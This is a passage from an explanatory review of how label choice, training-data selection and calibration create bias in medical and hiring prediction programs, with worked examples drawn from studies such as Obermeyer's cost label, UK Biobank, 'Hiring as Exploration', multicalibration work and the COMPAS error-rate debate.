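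US law has since addressed such tools directly, though not labels in particular. A 2024 federal rule prohibits discrimination in health programmes through "patient care decision support tools", and covered organisations had until May 2025 to comply. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that enforcement was uncertain because the health department had been reorganised and online guidance removed. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) reports that a court has voided some of the rule's provisions on gender identity.

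### Other medical labels

Many alternatives to predicting cost also measure how much care people receive. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, reviewed four programs that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They considered the label a potential problem in all four. Whether someone returns depends on insurance, willingness to seek help and what local hospitals can offer, so a patient who needs to come back but can't counts as a success. Wang and colleagues based their judgment on a list of questions rather than on measured errors, and none of the validation studies they found had compared the programs' performance for Black and White patients.

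*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) examined a program at UC Davis Health in California that predicts a similar label, emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. The health system chose this outcome in advance because it wanted to reduce both. Among 114,311 patients, Black and Hispanic people went into hospital more often than White people with the same score, although the scores were too high for everyone. Unlike Impact Pro, this program was miscalibrated for its own label. If some patients also stayed away from hospital when they needed it, the program understated their needs even more. Black patients did not do worse on every measure, however. At the threshold the health system used, the program identified 51% of the Black patients who later had an unplanned stay, compared with 39% of the White patients who did.

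A label can also cause trouble by coming closer to the target. Some programs that help doctors decide whom to screen for lung cancer predict the chance of getting the disease. Another predicts the years of life that a person would gain from screening, which sounds like the better question. But Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, report a concern that this label could disadvantage Black people, who have a shorter average life expectancy, for reasons that researchers trace to income, geography and other social conditions. Suppose two people each have a 3% chance of lung cancer, and screening would save one in five of those who have it. If the first would otherwise live another 15 years and the second another 10, then

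expected gain = 0.03 × 0.2 × 15 = 0.09 years for the first

expected gain = 0.03 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.06 years for the second

A threshold of 0.08 years would screen only the first. Both estimates may be correct, so better measurement won't settle whether the threshold is fair. People who think medicine should produce as many years of life as possible will accept the result. Others will object that the threshold gives less care to people whose lives are already shorter because of poverty.

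### What to predict about an applicant

Employers have several labels to choose from, and the ones closest to the target exist for the fewest people.

| Label | Who has one | What it reflects besides ability |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decision | Every past applicant | The preferences of whoever decided |
| Recruiter's or manager's rating | People who got an interview or a job | The rater's opinion of the person's group |
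| Resemblance to current staff | Any applicant, once the employer has picked its model employees | Who applied and got in before |
| Later job performance | People who got the job | The work, support and opportunities each person received |

*Past decisions* are convenient to predict because they exist even for rejected applicants. A program trained on them learns to imitate the people who made them. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of St George's Medical School, which used a program trained on its earlier admissions decisions. The program learned to screen out women and racial minorities, and the school withdrew it.

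*Ratings* contain more detail than a yes or no, and a manager who has watched someone work knows more about them than a recruiter who has read their CV. But Obermeyer and colleagues mention that race and gender bias affect supervisors' ratings as well as employment decisions. The laboratory technicians' rating, which takes one point off every woman's score, has the same kind of label problem as in the example of the $700 patients.

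*Resemblance to current staff* can disadvantage a group even if nobody at the company has ever treated it unfairly. Imagine an employer that once had 900 male and 100 female applicants, and hired 10% of each. Its staff are now 90 men and 10 women. A program that predicts the old hiring decisions will learn that men and women have the same chance, 10%. Now suppose that half of today's applicants are women, and that another program scores people by how much more common their characteristics are among staff than among applicants:

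score for being a man = 90% / 50% = 1.8

score for being a woman = 10% / 50% = 0.2

The second program favours men by a factor of nine. It reflects the make-up of an old applicant pool, which is unrelated to ability. A developer can limit this by removing features that differ between men and women. Pymetrics, whose system uses a client's current employees as models, also tests its programs for unequal selection rates.

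*Later performance* is often the best label, but employers only have it for the people they hired. It can also mislead in the same way as medical bills. If a sales manager gives women poorer territories, their sales will understate their skill even if every figure is accurate. An employer can correct for this by comparing each person with others who worked the same territory. But many jobs have no countable output, and "performance" in those jobs usually means a manager's rating again. Length of service is easy to count, but if colleagues make work unpleasant for women, a program that predicts who will stay will correctly predict that women leave sooner.

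The best-known failure in hiring is a tool that Amazon built to assess résumés and later abandoned. It penalised applications from graduates of women's colleges. Coston attributes this to a bad proxy, because the label reflected bias in past hiring, while Wang and colleagues attribute it to unrepresentative data, because most of the applicants in the training period were men.

Adding more women's résumés might make up for a shortage but, as with the laboratory technicians, can't correct a prejudiced label. A shortage alone would make a program's guesses about women unreliable, but not obviously low. A consistent penalty fits a biased label better, or a label based on resemblance, which can turn a mostly male history into a penalty even if no one made a prejudiced decision.

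Coston proposes a test that could catch some failures of this kind before an employer uses the program. The tester takes an outcome that the program may legitimately predict, such as a student's grades, and one that it should not be predicting, such as gender. After calibrating the scores separately for each, the tester compares the average errors. The program passes if

average error on gender > average error on grades

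by more than chance would explain. In Coston's admissions example, the program passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive, because the test can miss a program that is sound. Passing doesn't clear a program either. If the permitted outcome is itself a prejudiced hiring decision, a program could predict that decision better than it predicts gender and still reproduce the prejudice. Depression is Coston's clinical example, where the worry is that a diagnostic tool might really be picking out people with anxiety or chronic pain, who may need different treatment.

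There is much less evidence about labels for hiring than for medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues could check a score against blood tests, but hiring has no comparable measure of who would have been a good employee.

### When more information makes a program worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the label differs from the target, giving a program every available feature can make it worse at predicting the target. Developers often include every feature because they expect the program to ignore the useless ones.

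Call the target Y and the label Y′. A simple program predicts the label from some features X, and a complex one also uses an extra feature Z. Both make the best possible prediction of the label from what they have. The theorem compares their average squared errors on the *target*:

error of complex − error of simple = G − 2C

Here G is how much adding Z improves prediction of the label, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the complex program's prediction and the target among people with the same X. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If C is zero or negative, the complex program does worse on the target whenever its predictions differ from the simple program's.

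In the common case where the program adds a fixed weight times Z to its prediction, the condition becomes easier to state. Adding Z does harm if, among people who are alike in X, Z is related to the label in one direction and to the target in the other. It also does harm if Z has no relation to the target at all. Opposite signs are sufficient but not necessary. If c is the weight that best predicts the label, b is the weight that would best predict the target, and V is the average variance of Z among people with the same X, the formula reduces to

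error of complex − error of simple = V × c × (c − 2b)

So a feature that points in the right direction can still do harm if the label makes it look more than twice as important as it is.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use policing as an example. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely than the other to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A program that predicts arrests will raise the person's score because of the neighbourhood, when it should lower the score.

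The same thing can happen with a biased rating. Suppose male and female technicians both have an average true quality of 6 out of 10, but raters take a point off every woman, so women's average rating is 5. About half of the gap between any technician's rating and their group's average is luck. A man and a woman both received a 7 last year.

| | Last rating | Likely true quality | Likely next rating |
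|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 7 | 6 + ½ × (7 − 6) = 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Woman | 7 | 6 + ½ × (7 − 5) = 7 | 7 − 1 = 6 |

The woman is probably the better technician but will probably get the lower rating. If equal numbers of men and women were rated 7 last year, a program that uses only that rating predicts 6.25 for both. A program that also uses gender, or can infer it from a college's name, predicts 6.5 for the man and 6 for the woman. The second program predicts ratings more accurately but ranks the two people in the wrong order.

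Extra information has the opposite effect here from the HbA1c example, where telling the program each patient's group removed a bias. In that example, the label was sound but a feature was misleading, and knowing the group let the program correct the feature. Here the raters' prejudice is in the label, so the extra information lets the program reproduce it more exactly.

For a test in medicine, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the data that Obermeyer's team had released, which are artificial but imitate the patterns in the real records, to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs. The complex model used 150 predictors covering demographics, current health and past spending, while the simple one used only the 128 that described current health. They then compared how well the two models found patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the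 following year. However many places the care programme had, the simple model found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients.

Past spending predicts future spending well, and much of the information it adds beyond a patient's current health is how easily that patient gets care. The researchers removed past spending and demographics together, so the result can't be used to determine how much harm each did. The program they tested also still predicts cost. Switching to a health label addresses the cause of the bias, but a hospital that can't obtain one can only leave out features.

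Diagnostic programs can have the same problem because a recorded diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor. Wang and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction program in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is relevant to predicting a stroke, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, who are presumably more likely to have a stroke recorded if they have one. A program that relies on these predictors may give low scores to people who rarely see a doctor, whatever their actual risk.

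Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that more features generally help if the label differs from the target only by random, independent noise. It is hard to know whether this condition holds, because checking how a feature relates to the target requires data on the target, and developers use a label because they lack those data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target for a small subset of people, even too few to train on, and using them to check which features help. A hospital could do this by giving a few hundred patients a full assessment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that compares candidate labels using about 1,000 patients. Where nobody can measure the target, the developer has to make assumptions about how the label came about, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions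 to see whether the choice of features changes.

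## How does the selection of training data create bias?

Even with a good label, a developer needs past cases to train on, and most of those come from ordinary hiring and medical care. These records cover only people who applied for a job, sought care or had a test. Some groups rarely appear in them, while others appear often but with missing outcomes or less accurate measurements.

### Too few cases

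Suppose a hospital's scans include 10 women with a certain disease, and a harmless marking appears on 20% of all scans. The probability that at least half of those women have the marking by chance is about 3%. But scans contain many details, and out of 1,000 unrelated harmless markings that are each this common, about 33 would appear in at least half of the women and look like signs of the disease. With 100 ill women, it would be almost impossible for a marking to appear in half of them by chance. The program also learns from men's scans, which helps protect women from these errors as long as the disease looks the same in both sexes.

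*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the mix of men and women in training data affects a program's performance. The researchers trained programs to recognise 14 chest diseases on equal-sized sets of X-rays, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images from women. Men and women had the same number of cases of each disease. The researchers scored the programs by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

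Programs trained only on images of men did worse on women, and vice versa. Even when 25% of the training images came from one sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than when both sexes were equally represented. Programs trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as programs trained on a set of the same size drawn entirely from that sex.

This lesson does not hold in every case. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on the same two public collections, NIH and CheXpert, but used one image per patient, because some patients had as many as 184. For collapsed lungs, programs tested on the NIH images did better on men even after training only on women. On CheXpert, the pattern was reversed. Cropping the lower two-fifths of every image, to test whether breast tissue was obscuring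 the lungs, did not close the gap. When the researchers trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images. The cause therefore seems to lie in those images or their labels, though the researchers could not identify it.

Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, show up on X-rays and are one possible source of bias. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that programs were more likely to classify a patient as healthy if there was no drain. They did worse on ill patients without drains and on healthy patients with them. A drain means a doctor has already found the problem, so the programs were partly detecting treatment rather than illness. If ill women in a collection had drains less often than ill men, a program would miss a larger share of the women, however many women the collection contained.

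In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when balancing groups in the training data helps. They took programs already trained on a random sample and retrained the last stage on 11 sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray program did equally well on older patients whether or not the retraining set included any, but a skin-image program was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the retraining set had no images from that source.

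Their explanation is that balance matters when a program represents two groups differently inside itself. Let ε be the largest difference between the groups' internal representations among patients with the same diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two versions retrained on different mixes, they prove that

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is close to zero, changing the mix of training data can hardly affect one group without affecting the others. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race changed little, while balancing it by camera view or procedure raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

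This conflicts with Larrazabal and colleagues' findings less than it may seem to, because Alloula and colleagues mostly began with programs already trained on X-rays of every group, whereas Larrazabal's programs had been trained on none from the missing sex. When Alloula and colleagues trained programs from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large. A developer who adapts a broadly trained model probably has less to gain from balancing the sexes than one who trains a model from scratch.

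Sometimes a program works just as well for a group missing from its training data. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, a review of healthcare research, describes a program that Noseworthy and colleagues developed on non-Hispanic white patients to detect a weakly pumping heart. It performed consistently across other racial and ethnic groups. But only testing the program on those groups could show this, and Alloula and colleagues warn against using results like theirs as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

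### Outcomes that nobody recorded

An employer learns how well people work only after hiring them, and a hospital learns a test result only after ordering the test. Their records have *selective labels*, meaning that an earlier decision determined whose outcome anyone would see. In a hypothetical example, two groups of patients are equally likely to have an infection, but doctors test group B less often.

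| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly infected | 100 | 100 |
| Tested | 400 | 150 |
| Tested and infected | 80 | 50 |
| Infection rate if untested patients count as healthy | 8% | 5% |
| Infection rate among tested patients only | 20% | 33% |

Suppose 10% of patients in both groups have an infection, but doctors test fewer people in group B. Developers often count untested patients as healthy, because a program trained only on tested patients may not work for anyone else. Group B then looks healthier than group A, and a program that can tell the groups apart will give group B lower risk scores. If the hospital now tests only patients with a predicted risk above 6%, it will test even fewer people in group B, and the next set of records will contain fewer of their infections. Leaving out untested patients instead makes group B look sicker than group A, because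 doctors tested only its more obvious cases.

A lower testing rate is not proof of a problem, since one group may simply have less disease. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, therefore define *undertesting* by comparing people with the same risk. Group B is undertested if, at some level of risk r,

P(tested | risk r, group B) < P(tested | risk r, group A)

They then used proofs and simulated patients to find out when undertesting makes a program rank one group less accurately than another. If the groups have the same features and the same pattern of disease, no gap appears, because the program cannot tell them apart. For the hospital in the table, the program would estimate an average risk of 6.5% for both groups, which is too low for both.

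Undertesting a group at higher risk creates a gap in AUC. Undertesting the lower-risk group has much less effect because there are fewer cases to miss. In the simulation, the difference in AUC was at most 0.01. When symptoms differ between groups, the result depends on whether doctors look for the right ones. If they order heart tests based on symptoms typical of men, they may miss some of the women at highest risk, and a program trained on the results will rank those women's risk too low.

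In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared how often Black and White patients were tested during emergency visits to hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a blood count. When the researchers paired visits by patients of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and urgency score, the rates were closer, at 63.0% and 61.3%. In the paired visits, White patients were also more likely to have blood cultures, which doctors use to look for serious infections (10.3% against 9.5%), but less likely to have troponin tests, which detect heart damage (17.2% against 19.3%). The results in Michigan were similar.

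These gaps are much smaller than the one in the table, and their direction depends on the disease. A program that predicts infections might underestimate Black patients' risk, while one that predicts heart damage might be trained on more complete labels for them. The study could not determine whether doctors tested Black patients too little or White patients too much. It also could not measure the effect on a program, because nobody knew the true diagnoses of the untested patients.

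UK Biobank, a research project, avoids that difficulty because it tested the blood of nearly everyone who joined, whether or not a doctor saw a need. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of those with blood sugar readings in the diabetic range, 19% had no record of diabetes. The equivalent figures were 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia.

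They then trained programs to choose 10% of undiagnosed people for testing. Those trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than those trained on the blood results. For diabetes, the entire loss was among non-white participants. The program trained on records found 32% of their undiagnosed cases, and the one trained on blood results found 89%. To do so, however, the program trained on blood results selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants, and only about 3% of those it selected had a reading in the diabetic range. That may be acceptable for a cheap blood test, but it comes close to testing everyone in the group.

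Among participants with anaemia, by contrast, 57% of the non-white participants already had a record of it, compared with 36% of the white participants. Poorer people were also more likely to have a record than richer people. The anaemia program trained on blood results improved most for men and for people under 55. A developer who assumed that minority patients always have less complete records would have corrected this program in the wrong direction.

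Most hospitals cannot test everyone, but they can use results from research or screening programmes. When Jeong and colleagues added the cases found by blood tests to the recorded diagnoses, they recovered part of the loss. UK Biobank's participants are healthier and better off than the general population, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

### Interviewing people to find out

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist whether or not anyone observes them, such as an undiagnosed illness, from labels that exist only if a person is accepted, such as job performance. An employer can therefore calculate selection rates, which depend only on its decisions, but not false negative rates. The paper proposes using real outcomes for accepted people and predicted outcomes for the rest. These predictions have to be based on what the employer knows about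 accepted people, so they are likely to be least reliable for groups it has seldom accepted.

An employer could instead interview some unfamiliar applicants in order to learn about them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a program that does this by ranking applicants on an optimistic estimate:

score = predicted chance of a hire + margin of uncertainty

Suppose a company has interviewed many people like one applicant and few like another. The program puts the first applicant's chance of success at 12%, give or take 2 points, and the second's at 10%, give or take 6. A standard program would choose the first applicant, who has the higher estimate. The exploring program compares the top of each range, 14% and 16%, and chooses the second. The result of the interview then goes into the training data and reduces the uncertainty about similar applicants. If several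 of them do badly, the program stops choosing applicants like them.

Li and colleagues tried this on 88,666 applications for business and data jobs at a large American company between 2016 and 2019. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees the company would hire |
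|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard program | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 27% |

Both programs chose people whom the company was far more likely to hire, but the standard one more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic. The exploring program more than doubled that share, though its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the standard program's.

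The programs' hiring figures are estimates, because nobody knows how the applicants whom recruiters rejected would have done at interview. Li and colleagues gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the ones each program would have chosen. This method works if recruiters had no useful information that the researchers lacked, which is plausible because recruiters saw little beyond the online form. The company had also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. This suggests that recruiters were not spotting ability that the researchers' data didn't show.

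The label "hired" is a weakness, however, because it records another human decision and would reflect any prejudice among the interviewers. Li and colleagues had job ratings for only a few employees, which gave tentative evidence that the people the programs chose also did well at work. The experiment was a simulation at one company, and the programs could learn only from people whom recruiters had actually interviewed. Li and colleagues found no report of an employer using a program of this kind.

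### Measurements that are worse for some groups

Pulse oximeters can read too high on darker skin. Suppose a hospital gives extra oxygen to patients whose reading is below 90%. A patient whose blood oxygen is 88% but whose device shows 91% won't receive it. A program that uses the reading to predict deaths could learn to predict a higher risk at 91% for patients with darker skin, provided it has enough of their records and some information that identifies them. But if the developer defines the label as "a reading below 90%", the program will learn to classify this patient as not having low oxygen.

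Even an instrument that is equally unreliable for everyone can put one group at a disadvantage. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that random errors in a feature pull a program's predictions towards the overall average. In the simplest case, where a program has to estimate a true value from one noisy reading,

prediction = overall average + λ × (reading − overall average)

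λ = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If an aptitude test has an overall average of 50 and λ is 0.8, the program's predictions for a small group of applicants with a true average of 70 will average 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66. The program underestimates large high-scoring groups less because they largely determine the overall average. A group with a low true average would benefit because its predictions would be too high.

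Instrument error can bias the data even when everybody is tested. HbA1c readings can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in other people with the same blood sugar, so some participants whom Jeong and colleagues counted as having undiagnosed diabetes may not have had it. This error may explain part of the program's apparent success with non-white participants. Equipment can also limit whom the data describes. In the Spanish study of hearing loss, most participants had cochlear implants from the same manufacturer, so Arias-Duart and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to people with other implants.

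### Why deleting race or sex doesn't remove the difference

Suppose five details of a CV are each twice as common among women as among men and are otherwise unrelated. If half of the applicants are women, the odds that a CV with all five belongs to a woman are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. A developer who checked the details one at a time might find none that looked like a substitute for sex.

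Medical records also contain clues to a patient's race. Sun and colleagues found that the odds of having at least one negative description in doctors' notes were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for other patients. A program that reads the notes can pick up this difference even if the developer has deleted the patient's race.

A developer may not be able to see what information a program uses from an image. According to Trafton, writing for MIT News, researchers reported in 2022 that programs could predict patients' race from chest X-rays, which even the most skilled radiologists can't do. This ability does not prove that a program uses race in diagnosis, but the same team later found that the programs best at predicting race, sex and age also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy. Forcing programs to discard this information narrowed the gaps, which makes it more likely that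 the programs had been using it, though the gaps did not always narrow at other hospitals.

The way researchers recruit participants can make such information useful to a program. In the Spanish project, healthy volunteers tended to be younger than patients, because older people without the diseases were hard to find. A program could therefore tell many volunteers from patients by signs of age. In the Alzheimer's study, women were two to four years younger than men at every stage of the disease, so a program might confuse the signs of age, sex and illness.

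Sex can become a shortcut in the same way if most of the ill people in the data are men. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* examined this with photoacoustic tomography, which uses light and sound to make images of the body. The researchers trained programs on sets in which disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or confined to men, and concluded that such shortcuts lead to sex bias. Data with equal numbers of men and women can therefore still cause this bias if most of the ill people are men and most of the healthy people are women.

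A program can still benefit under-represented groups when race and sex are left out of its data. Li and colleagues also ran their exploring program without race, ethnicity or gender, and it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. Unusual education or work experience was enough to make the program's predictions about an applicant uncertain.

### When will more data help?

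Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a program's error in each group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

*Noise* is the error that would remain even if the program made the best possible use of its features. *Bias*, used here in its statistical sense, is the error from a program too rigid to fit the group. *Variance* is the error from which cases happened to be in the training data, as with the harmless markings on the 10 women's scans. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, with some extra weights when the prediction is a yes or no.

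Training on more cases reduces variance, and a more flexible program may reduce statistical bias. Noise falls only if the developer measures something new about people, such as an additional blood test or a more detailed work history.

A developer can estimate how much more data would help by training on samples of increasing size and plotting each group's error. Chen and colleagues found that the errors followed a curve that falls steeply and then levels off. Here are two invented groups with n records each:

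error in group A = 0.10 + 2/√n

error in group B = 0.14 + 2/√n

The error is 12% for group A, with 10,000 records, and about 20% for group B, with 1,000. Collecting another 9,000 records from group B would reduce its error to 16% and halve the gap. But even with unlimited records from both groups, a gap of four percentage points would remain.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on census data, using a program that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They left sex out of the data, but the program still missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. The researchers estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the program missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7%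 of high-earning men, so a more detailed breakdown of managerial jobs might help more than extra records.

"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" tested a program that used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but Hispanic patients, at 3.4%, had the lowest error rate. The size of a group was thus a poor guide to how accurate the program was for it. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. In early trials, training a separate program for each group increased errors for every group, because each program had fewer cases to learn from.

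AEquity, the tool mentioned earlier for comparing candidate labels, can also estimate how hard the groups are to learn, separately and together, from less than 10% of the training data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* explains that balanced collection is enough if a model performs poorly on a group only because the group is scarce in the data. If the group's patients are more varied than those in other groups, the developer should collect new cases only from that group. On chest X-rays, following this advice reduced the gaps in AUC between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis.

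Chen and colleagues deliberately set aside errors in the labels, and their curves can't reveal them. If a developer collected ten times as many records from the hospital that undertests group B, the program's error would fall and level off as expected, but half of the group's infected patients would still be labeled healthy.

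## Can a well-calibrated score still disadvantage a group?

A well-calibrated score can still lead a hospital to miss far more ill people in one group than in another. Calibration, the usual test of a trained program's scores, checks whether a score of 0.3 means the same probability in every group. If it does, a doctor or recruiter has no reason to read it differently for different people.

### Checking the score group by group

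Let S be the score, G the group, and Y the outcome, which is 1 for people with the condition or quality and 0 for everyone else. A score is calibrated within groups if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker definition of calibration, which requires only that people with the same score have the same probability of the outcome in every group. If people who score 0.3 have a 40% chance of being ill in every group, the score can meet this definition but not the stricter one. The weaker definition is an accepted standard of fairness in educational and psychological testing, where a test that meets it is called "free from predictive bias".

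To check calibration, a tester sorts people into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share who turned out positive. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of people in the bin) × |share positive − average score|

The tester has to check calibration separately for each group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the groups are combined.

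| | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Group B | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The score matches the real risk across all patients, but it is too low for group A and too high for group B. If the hospital treats patients with a predicted risk above 35%, it turns away all the group A patients in the table, although their real risk is 40%. If it lowers the threshold to 25%, it treats all the group B patients, whose real risk is only 20%.

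Calibration is hard to check in small groups. Even if a score s is well calibrated, the share of n people with that score who turn out positive varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)/n). At a score of 0.3, that is about 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 people and 6.5 points for 50, so a 10-point gap in a group of 50 could be due to chance.

Successful treatment can also make a sound score look wrong, as *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explains. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients who all score 0.4 and would have a 40% chance of a heart attack without treatment. The hospital gives only group A a drug that halves the risk, so group A has 20 heart attacks and group B has 40. The score appears to overestimate group A's risk, but a developer who lowered group A's scores would take the drug away from people who need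 it. The tester should instead compare the scores with what would have happened without treatment, which the tester can only estimate.

Calibration is harder for employers to check because they can test a score only on the people they hired. Any check also relies on the recorded label, so in the care-management program that Obermeyer's team studied, the program's score could be calibrated for cost but not for illness.

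### Groups within groups

A score can be calibrated for women, for men, for Black patients and for white patients, and still be miscalibrated for Black women. Suppose 400 patients all score 0.3.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 of 100 ill | 20 of 100 ill | 60 of 200 |
| White | 20 of 100 ill | 40 of 100 ill | 60 of 200 |
| Both | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

Every total comes to 30%, but none of the four smaller groups has a risk of 30%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a remedy, *multicalibration*, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). The developer chooses a large collection of overlapping groups and a tolerance α, and requires roughly that

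|share positive − s| ≤ α, among people with score s in every group in the collection

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes a practical way to do this with a fixed list of groups. The procedure finds the combination of group and score bin with the largest gap between scores and outcomes, and corrects the scores there. In the example, it might begin by raising Black women's scores to 0.4. Because the groups overlap, correcting one group's scores can miscalibrate another's, so the procedure repeats until no large gap is left.

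The correction procedure has to stop eventually, because each correction reduces the average squared error, which starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero. If a combination contains a share m of all the people and its scores are off by d on average, shifting them by d reduces that error by m × d². If the procedure only corrects gaps of at least 5 percentage points in combinations that contain at least 1% of people, each correction removes at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, so it needs at most 40,000 corrections. For tiny groups, the limit is much higher and the gaps are more likely to be due to chance.

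Companies have made little use of multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the need to list the groups by hand, the difficulty of running existing methods on very large datasets, and the risk of making predictions worse in other ways. Its method, built at Meta, needs no list and often improves other measures of performance. In medicine, a particular worry is that the adjustment will harm ranking. According to *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025), an earlier tool that adjusted survival predictions after training became less able to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The paper proposes addressing both calibration and this ability during training. An outside auditor may also have a harder job than the developer, because *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*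 (2026) proves that measuring how far a given score falls short of multicalibration can take more computation than building a score that achieves it.

### One threshold, unequal misses

Suppose a score is calibrated in both of two groups, and 20% of each group have the disease.

| Score | Group A | Ill in group A | Group B | Ill in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 760 | 38 | 600 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 18 | 300 | 90 |
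| 0.8 | 180 | 144 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the hospital finds 144 of the 200 ill people in group A and 80 of the 200 in group B, so it misses 28% of group A's cases and 60% of group B's. The scores are well calibrated in both groups, and 80% of the people flagged in each group are ill. But the program has less information about group B, so it gives many of the group's ill members a score of 0.3, the same score it gives a larger number of healthy people.

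Lowering the threshold to 0.25 cuts the misses to 19% in group A and 15% in group B. But the hospital then sends 29% of group B's healthy members for needless tests, compared with 10% of group A's. Moving the threshold only changes what kind of harm group B suffers. To remove that harm, the developer would have to find information that separates group B's ill members from its healthy ones.

Hiring programs can also disadvantage applicants with unfamiliar backgrounds this way. If a program lacks the data to distinguish good graduates of a little-known college from the rest, it may give all of them a score near the college's average. That score is calibrated, but if it is below the threshold, none of them gets an interview. Multicalibration helps only if the developer has information that distinguishes the good graduates and uses it to define some of the groups.

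### Why the error rates can't all match

The best-known argument over calibration began with COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the program's maker, replied that the defendants it rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that Northpointe's finding made some difference in error rates between the two groups unavoidable.

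Her proof uses each group's base rate (p), false negative rate (FNR), false positive rate (FPR) and positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who are truly positive.

In a group of N people, Np are positive, and the program correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them. Out of every 100 people flagged, 100 × PPV are correct and the rest are false alarms, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms. Dividing that by the N(1 − p) negative people gives

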